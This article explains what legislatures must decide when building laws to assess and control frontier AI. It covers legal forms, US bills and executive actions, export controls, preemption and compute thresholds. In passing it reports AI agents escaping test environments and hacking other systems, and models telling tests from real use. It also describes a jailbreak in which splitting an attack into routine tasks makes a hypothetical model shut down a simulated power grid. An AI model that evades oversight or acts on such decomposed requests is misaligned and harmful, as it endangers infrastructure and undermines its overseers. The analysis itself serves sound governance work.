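# National laws for assessing and controlling AI safety risks: what a legislature has to decide

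## What a national assessment and control regime consists of

A national assessment and control regime is the set of laws, institutions and tests that a state uses to find out how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) model is and to act on the findings. For the assessment, someone examines the model, and usually the company behind it, and reports whether the model could cause serious harm. For control, an official with legal authority can make the company change the model, limit who uses it, suspend it or withdraw it. A regime needs both parts because assessment alone only produces reports, and officials who lack an assessment have to guess when to act.

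Until recently developers mostly policed themselves. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Events in 2026 pushed legislatures to act. In April the US company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. In the summer companies disclosed that AI agents, models that plan and act with little human help, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. After one such hack by an OpenAI model, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Meanwhile, the Trump administration had issued an executive order on voluntary testing in June and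 imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models out of public use. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that wants a statute with court review, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration did this without explicit authority from Congress. By September Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

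### Models, weights and the companies responsible for them

A model is a computer program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something. These laws concern general-purpose models, which can write prose, produce software and operate a computer, among other things. The developer feeds such a model enormous quantities of data instead of writing its rules by hand, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a network to improve the outputs. These strengths are numbers called the model's weights.

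Weights matter to a legislature because anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some developers deliberately publish the weights, making the model "open-weight". Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its protections more easily, and that it runs where the developer cannot monitor it. An order to withdraw a model therefore has very little effect once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, though it can be effective while they are only on one company's servers.

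Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It roughly indicates how capable the model is likely to be, and a developer can estimate it before any testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill since revised by one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about 116 days. The bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other substantial modification. Its definition does not mention the computing used when people run the model, although much of the recent improvement in AI has come from that computing.

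Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. Because that level changes, a threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations can only approximate which models qualify.

A model also differs from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Such additions can make the system safer, as filters do, or more capable, as tools and memory do when they let a model work as an agent. An assessor who tests only the model may therefore reach different conclusions from one who tests the finished product.

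The developer trains the model and the deployer puts it to use. Often one company does both, but a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model is only a deployer. Definitions of deployment differ. Bengio and colleagues include a company's use of a model on its own premises. In the FRONTIER Act, to "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, and handing it over mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A duty that began only at deployment in this narrower sense would not cover the period when a company's own staff or agents were already working with the model. To cover that period, the bill names internal use separately in several places. It also treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a sufficiently large training run, before there is a finished model to examine.

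### Capability, safeguards and risk

Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. People often confuse the two, and a law that confuses them will regulate the wrong thing.

The risk a model poses depends on who can use it and what safeguards are in place, as well as on what it can do. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software may pose little risk if the developer offers it only to vetted hospital security teams and logs everything they do. If the developer publishes the weights, the risk is much larger, even though the model's capabilities are the same. Safeguards are measures that help prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering dangerous inputs or outputs, monitoring users, and limiting the model's access to the internet. None is reliable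 by itself. Users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, so developers layer several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

Risk also depends on what an attacker could do without the model. If a search engine returns the same instructions, the model has added little. The FRONTIER Act reflects this in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committing, with no meaningful human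 oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Capability is easier to measure than risk, since an assessor can set tasks and count successes. Estimating risk also requires judgments about users, attackers, victims and defences, which are harder to check. Most assessments therefore start with capability and infer risk from it. This approach can fail at the first step. Bengio and colleagues found that results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

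The word "control" is similarly ambiguous. Engineers use it to mean the ability to steer a system's behaviour or halt it. In law, a control power obliges a company to do something about its model. Because these powers work through the company, even an official with broad powers may be unable to stop a model that the company itself can no longer stop.

### Two meanings of "security"

"AI security" can mean protecting an AI system from attackers, such as thieves who want the weights or saboteurs who corrupt the training data. It can also mean protecting society from the AI system. A system can be secure in one sense but not the other. A company that guards its weights well may still sell a model that helps customers break into power stations, and a harmless model may be stored on a badly protected server.

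Specialists have tried to narrow the meaning of "safety", but they draw the line in different places. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) divides the field by intent, so that safety covers unintended failures and security covers deliberate attacks. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious misuse, and security as resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. If a terrorist asks a model that hasn't been tampered with for help with a pathogen, that is a safety problem under the glossary's definition but looks more like a security problem under a division by intent.

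Legislators have used these terms even more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes US policy as apparently shifting from AI safety to AI security, which it explains as protecting AI from external threats. But the June order that prompted this remark also directs agencies to assess how models might be used for offensive hacking, which concerns security in the other sense, protection against threats from AI. An amendment to the annual defence bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), combines both senses in one definition. Its "covered artificial intelligence security risk" includes the potential of AI to help build weapons of mass destruction, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape oversight, or improve itself in ways that could lead to any of these. It also includes the potential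 of AI to be stolen by certain foreign states or to be vulnerable to unauthorised access.

A broad definition of this sort is defensible because one danger can lead to another. For example, a thief who takes a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A broad security assessment examines whether a model or service could cause serious harm and whether its protections work, including those against theft. But a drafter should know which sense of "security" each clause needs, since the remedies can conflict. Outside assessors learn more with greater access, but every additional copy of sensitive material creates another opportunity for theft. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about the government's own computers, which would become an attractive target once they held details of many companies' models.

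The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators of Chinese law have to choose between them. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of a Chinese national standard for generative AI services by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety", although the standard's own English title uses "security". CSET says in a note that it chose "safety" because the text is chiefly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

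The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", but in Chinese policy it also covers the political security of the state. When leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan* in December 2024, its English version used the phrase "AI safety and security", and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with foreign developers on safeguards. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading because ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to official standards that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list of risks. The dispute is partly about emphasis, since the same standards also cover some dangers that any country would recognise. Still, a legislator who reads that China requires a "security assessment" before release should not assume that the assessors are mainly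 checking for loss of control or for a model's ability to help with weapons.

### The seven decisions

Every regime has to settle the following matters. A bill that omits one usually leaves it to a regulator or to the companies. The examples come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act and from three bills that were before Congress or in draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares those three bills.

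1. Legal form: whether developers take part by choice, must publish and report, or need approval before release. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.
2. Coverage: which models and which companies fall under the law. The July text starts from training compute and adds heavier duties for companies with more revenue and more spending on AI.
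3. Assessor: who does the examining. It can be the developer, a private body that the state licenses, or the state. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers.
4. Access: what the assessor may see and touch, from the product that customers get to internal records, versions without safeguards, or the weights themselves.
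5. Standard: how safe is safe enough, and who says so. Under SAFE the government would set the standards. The July FRONTIER text asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
6. Test method: how the assessor gathers evidence. Options include fixed sets of tasks, red-teaming (in which testers hunt for ways to make the model misbehave) and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and without it.
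7. Control powers: what officials can order when the answer is bad, on what finding, for how long, and with what appeal.

The order of decisions matters somewhat, because early choices limit later ones. Under a voluntary scheme, assessors cannot require access that a developer refuses. A standard that weighs benefits against risks requires evidence about benefits, which hacking tests do not provide. A power to suspend a model is useful only if a test gives an answer in time to act on it.

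An invented case shows how the decisions fit together under the July FRONTIER text, using the procedures described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company trains a model, Heron, with 3 × 10^26 operations. The law binds the company but does not make it wait for a permit (legal form). Heron is over the compute line, and over the past three years the company has taken in $6 billion and spent $14 billion on AI, which puts it in the highest tier (coverage). The company must therefore retain a licensed private verifier (assessor), who can demand unredacted records at any time (access) and who judges whether Heron's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (standard). Following the plan on which it was licensed, the verifier tests Heron on a replica of a regional power grid's control network. Heron refuses a plain request to attack, but when a tester splits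 the request into twenty routine maintenance tasks, it shuts the grid down (test method). The verifier concludes that the risk is imminent and has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who issues a provisional order suspending Heron for up to 45 days (control powers). The company can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, or it can fix the safeguard and meet the order's conditions for lifting the suspension.

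## Choosing the legal form, from voluntary testing to approval before release

The legal form of a regime determines what officials can do when a developer refuses to cooperate. A legislature can choose among four main forms or combine several in one law. Under voluntary testing, a developer lets the government examine its model and can stop at any time. A published-framework law requires the developer to publish how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, and to follow what it publishes. A compulsory audit adds an outsider who checks the developer's work. Under approval before release, the developer may not release the model until an official agrees.

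These legal forms would have different effects on Heron, the hypothetical model that attacks a power grid when a tester splits the request into small tasks.

| Legal form | What the law can compel | What would happen to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | Testers find the flaw only if the company lets them in, and the company can release Heron anyway |
| Published framework | Publication of the company's own rules, and compliance with them | The company breaks the law only if its framework promised a test or safeguard that it then left out |
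| Compulsory outside audit | Access for an auditor, and a report | The auditor may report the flaw, but Heron stays on sale unless officials have a separate power to stop it |
| Approval before release | Delay until an official decides | Heron stays off the market until the company fixes the flaw or persuades the official |

A government can start voluntary testing without waiting for the legislature, as the United States did in June 2026.

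### The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

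The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. Press reports misread the period as a review before public release, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which anyone else must get access. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and Trump dropped it over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

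The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration gave up very little by doing so because, as Just Security notes, it could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without statutory authority, and the order relies on none.

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Another gap is that the benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen might never be covered.

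### The export order of 12 June

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger instrument. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the public version). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

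Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but the technical point matters to anyone drafting a standard, because a law that forbids release while any bypass exists would in practice be a ban. Anthropic did not oppose government power to block unsafe models in principle, but wanted a transparent process set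 out in statute.

Officials published neither the letter nor their evidence, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. According to the Brennan Center, another company had told the government about the loophole, and officials were apparently concerned that foreign adversaries could exploit it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and no review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. Some observers suspected retaliation. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied any connection.

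Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had shared the list of participants with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the model broadly.

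The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

### Why export law was a poor fit

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it applied to every foreign national in the world.

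The legal basis Commerce cited was narrower than its order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines Commerce's letter, which the press had published. One provision Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about those countries should apply to, say, a Canadian dentist. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That power fits the order better but still requires an export.

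It is harder to say whether anything was exported. A person using Fable sends text over the internet and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" technology or source code. Commerce had explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. It had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

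The government's best reply is that access to a model begins to resemble a transfer of the technology if distillation can extract the model's abilities. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the finished program a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. The analogy is good but not decisive, because distillation may be much cheaper relative to the value of what it extracts.

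Other legal routes had problems too. The Commerce Department could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had announced it would rescind the Biden-era rule containing that category. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. Legion Legaltech raised this point, among others, when it sued the government on 23 June.

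Export law also produced a remedy that did not match the danger. If Fable could help a hacker attack a hospital, an American hacker was as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. Americans lost access because the rule was hard to comply with. The July FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency orders. An administration could still try to justify an export order on some other ground, such as foreign espionage.

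### Whether the scheme became licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. A licensing system normally has a rule against release without permission, an official who grants or refuses permission, and a penalty for releasing without it.

All of these briefly existed for Fable and Mythos. Commerce required a licence before any foreigner could use them, and violating export law carries penalties. But the requirement came after release, applied to one company and ended in less than three weeks. GPT-5.6 was subject only to a request. OpenAI launched it broadly 12 days after the preview began, well within the executive order's 30 days. An official defending the scheme could fairly say that OpenAI worked with the government for less than two weeks and then released its product. The Center itself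 accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

The argument for calling it licensing depends on what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market without warning, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much this influenced its decision. The two episodes show that the administration could delay a major release by asking, which is more power than the text of the order grants, but they do not establish what would happen to a developer that refused.

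The arrangement also gave the government power without the protections of a licensing law. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody had defined when the government's 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. About 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published criteria for choosing them. Because the order creates no rights enforceable in court, a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30 days.

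De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle and proposes rules that would make it fair: published categories of dangerous capability, a time limit, release by default when the limit expires, written reasons and an appeal. The tests could stay secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades, combining public thresholds for encryption strength and computer performance with classified assessment methods.

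### Published frameworks in California, New York and Illinois

States took a different course. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

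New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the same model, with published safety rules, incident reporting and a new state office to oversee developers. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in May 2026. Later federal bills would have to either displace these three state frontier laws or leave them in place.

The July FRONTIER Act describes such a framework in more detail. A large developer would have to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to explain how it uses outside assessors, protects its weights from theft, and responds to incidents.

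This form suits a field where the tests are still immature. A legislature does not have to know which test for hacking ability is best, because companies can improve their methods without waiting for it to amend the law. The form does not delay releases, and it lets outsiders compare what companies promise. If a company promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can prosecute a clear violation.

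The weakness is that companies write their own promises. A law that punishes broken promises gives them a reason to be vague, because "we will conduct appropriate testing" is much harder to violate than "we will spend 500 hours trying to make the model attack a power grid". A company can also lower its standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days after the change to publish a justification, so it could drop a safeguard weeks before explaining why. The bill tries to limit both problems by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

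The effect of a legal form will depend on enforcement as well as on the law's text. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to assess and reduce risks and report to the government. It does not require them to get government approval before releasing a model.

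### Compulsory outside audit

A company may not do what it promised, so a law can require an audit. The July FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee.

A developer can pass a compliance audit even if its promise was too weak. Suppose Heron's developer promised 200 hours of testing by people trying to misuse the model. The auditor confirms the 200 hours, and the company passes. If every tester made plain requests and none split an attack into small tasks, the flaw would remain. For the largest developers, the bill therefore also has a licensed verifier assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

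Even an adequacy audit usually leaves the decision to release with the company, so officials need a control power to stop a release. The audit gives the state better information and makes it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

### Approval before release and S. 2938

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, comes closer to requiring approval before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

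That penalty would take a larger share of revenue from a smaller company. Heron's developer, with $6 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $5.5 million a day, so the minimum fine would equal 18% of its revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and would lose less than 1%. However, the bill sets no maximum, so a larger company could face a larger fine.

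S. 2938 does not require a model to pass a test before release, though it is often described as a licensing bill. It requires the developer to take part in the testing program and hand over materials. The department would test the model and give the developer a formal report, but the developer could lawfully release the model even if it performed terribly. The bill could still delay release, because it sets no time limit on the department's requests, and a developer that has not answered one is out of compliance.

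The programme would mainly collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any certification or licensing it thought necessary. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A drafter who wants full approval has to add a standard, an official with power to refuse, a deadline and an appeal. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, starts with a requirement for approval.

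### Arguments for and against approval

Approval is the only one of the four forms that makes prevention the default. Under the others, officials learn of a danger and then have to act quickly enough to stop it. This matters most for open-weight models, since a decision made a week after release is too late. Approval also shifts the work to companies. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the proposed SAFE AI Act, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That outline proposes less than full approval, but the same reasoning supports full approval.

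The most common objection to requiring approval before release is delay. Testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and fixes take time. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is enough and points out that the agencies involved are weak. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of those in charge of the federal scheme, has lost a third of its staff. If an understaffed agency has to approve every model, staff shortages will delay releases even when the evidence is ready. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that finds flaws in hospital software helps the people who repair it. Allowing release when the agency misses a deadline limits the wait but can let a dangerous model through, while refusing release by default can hold back a safe one. Legislators have to choose which error they prefer, and they could reasonably choose differently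 for open weights than for a model that the company can switch off.

A subtler danger is regulatory capture. Officials who must approve a complicated product depend on the companies that understand it, and those companies can shape the rules to suit themselves. A Just Security essay identifies this problem in the federal scheme, where the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Large companies gain a say in who receives new models early, while smaller ones struggle to take part. Public criteria in a statute can reduce the problem, but a company with 50 lawyers will still have an advantage over one with two. The same essay warns that making the present process mandatory would further entrench the companies already involved.

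An administration could use the power to approve models to punish companies or favor its allies. The Center for American Progress imagines one secretly giving a political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but in the actual dispute with Anthropic, a federal judge concluded that the "supply chain risk" designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The risk of abuse is a good reason to require written findings and court review, but a weaker reason to avoid a statute altogether, since the events of June took place without one.

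Perhaps the best objection to requiring approval before release is that checking at release may be too late. The AI agents that hacked other systems in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them. S. 2938 would require developers to take part in its programme from the start of a training run, but its ban applies only to providing access outside the company. To prevent this kind of accident, an approval law would have to cover internal use too, so a company would need government permission for its own research.

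### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts would ask whether Congress had clearly authorised the approval system, because the Supreme Court required such authorisation in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. An agency that stretches an export statute to cover every foreign user of an AI model would be open to challenge on that ground. Congress can answer that challenge by stating who may block a model, on what finding and for how long.

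Free speech is harder to deal with, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. Whether that suspicion would extend to an approval law for AI depends partly on whether weights and outputs count as speech, which is unsettled. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Publishing weights resembles publishing code more closely than selling access to a hosted service does. The constitutional objection may therefore be strongest for open-weight models, where the safety argument for approval is also strongest.

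An approval law with the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that let an agency delay its decision indefinitely. The censor had to act within a short fixed period, go to court to stop a film and bear the burden of proof, and a judge had to decide promptly. The standard for approval should also concern what a model can do, such as hack into a power station, and not the opinions it expresses. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release, which a statute could expressly forbid.

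Laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks face a milder version of the problem, because they compel companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech were probably unconstitutional. A duty to report factual results about hacking or weapons should be easier to defend than a duty to take a position on a political controversy.

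### Whether federal law should displace state law

Preemption determines whether a federal statute adds to state laws or replaces them. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use or deployment. In a document, Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's text did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier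 safety, but thought its preemption so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced with four colleagues on 23 July as H.R. 9925, would preempt state law on fewer subjects. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. But the bill dropped the three-year limit, leaving the preemption section with no expiry date.

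The preemption applies to anyone who builds an AI model, so it is also broader than the bill's main duties, which apply only to large developers of models above 10^26 operations. If a state required a company training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations to publish its tests for catastrophic risk, federal law would block the requirement without replacing it. The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal law, or any obligation that goes beyond it, and whether existing state laws survive may depend on which reading a court adopts.

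Supporters want one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised "uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. This argument is good on paperwork, since three states could require three different reports on the same model, but less persuasive on safety, because a company can usually satisfy several minimum standards by meeting the strictest. Preemption also leaves no state rules to fall back on if the federal standard proves weak or the agency lacks staff to enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill would displace state safeguards while giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the federal scheme.

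The proposals were still changing in November. On the 19th, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling", would require safety frameworks and incident reports nationally while letting states go further. Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments and had not published a bill.

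The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which contains the preemption clause, is therefore still the one with a formal bill number. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then, including S. 2938, will have to be reintroduced.

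## Deciding which models and developers the law covers

Officials can examine or block a model only if the law covers it. Drafters have based coverage on four criteria: how much computing went into training the model, how large the developer is, what the model can do, and what people use it for.

| Trigger | Example | When the developer knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act; more than 10^25 for presumed "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act | While planning the training run | Models that reach the same ability with less computing |
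| Developer size | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months in the FRONTIER Act | From its accounts | Rich laboratories with few customers |
| Measured capability | A classified threshold for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 | After testing | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| Type of use | The EU's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | When someone picks a use | Misuse, and models with no fixed purpose |

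Regulating by use works well when a product has one purpose. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate, so the law can require its maker to check for that. China's rules for generative AI also depend on use, since they apply to services that companies offer to the public. But a general-purpose model can write a wedding speech or search a hospital's software for flaws, and a criminal will not disclose the second use. Laws about catastrophic risk therefore rely mostly on the other triggers.

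A threshold based on capability comes closest to what legislators worry about. A model as good at hacking as Mythos would qualify however little its developer spent on training it. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, so a model may escape the law if its developer tests it badly or not at all. The executive order makes this problem worse by keeping its threshold secret, so a company has to ask the government whether a model meets it.

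The EU AI Act uses both compute and capability to identify models that pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A company can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold. Its preliminary guidance on AI agents lists a model's autonomy and use of tools among the factors that can determine whether a model is designated. It is sensible to use a simple numerical test for most models and judgment for the exceptions, though this depends on officials noticing the exceptions.

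### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces of text the model processes, often a word or part of one. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the formula includes only these "active" parameters.

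Suppose a laboratory trains a model called Plover, with 400 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Plover is 4% below the US line. The laboratory then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This adds 10% to the computation used so far, or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and brings the total to about 1.06 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act counts later training toward the total, so Plover becomes a frontier model a little under halfway through the reinforcement learning.

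A laboratory that wanted to avoid the law could train Plover on 37 trillion tokens instead of 40. With the same 10% for reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the model, though it would probably be almost as capable. Developers can stay just under any numerical threshold, but here they also do the counting, and the formula is only an approximation. A statute therefore needs rules about what to include, such as failed runs and the many attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines on general-purpose models to this subject.

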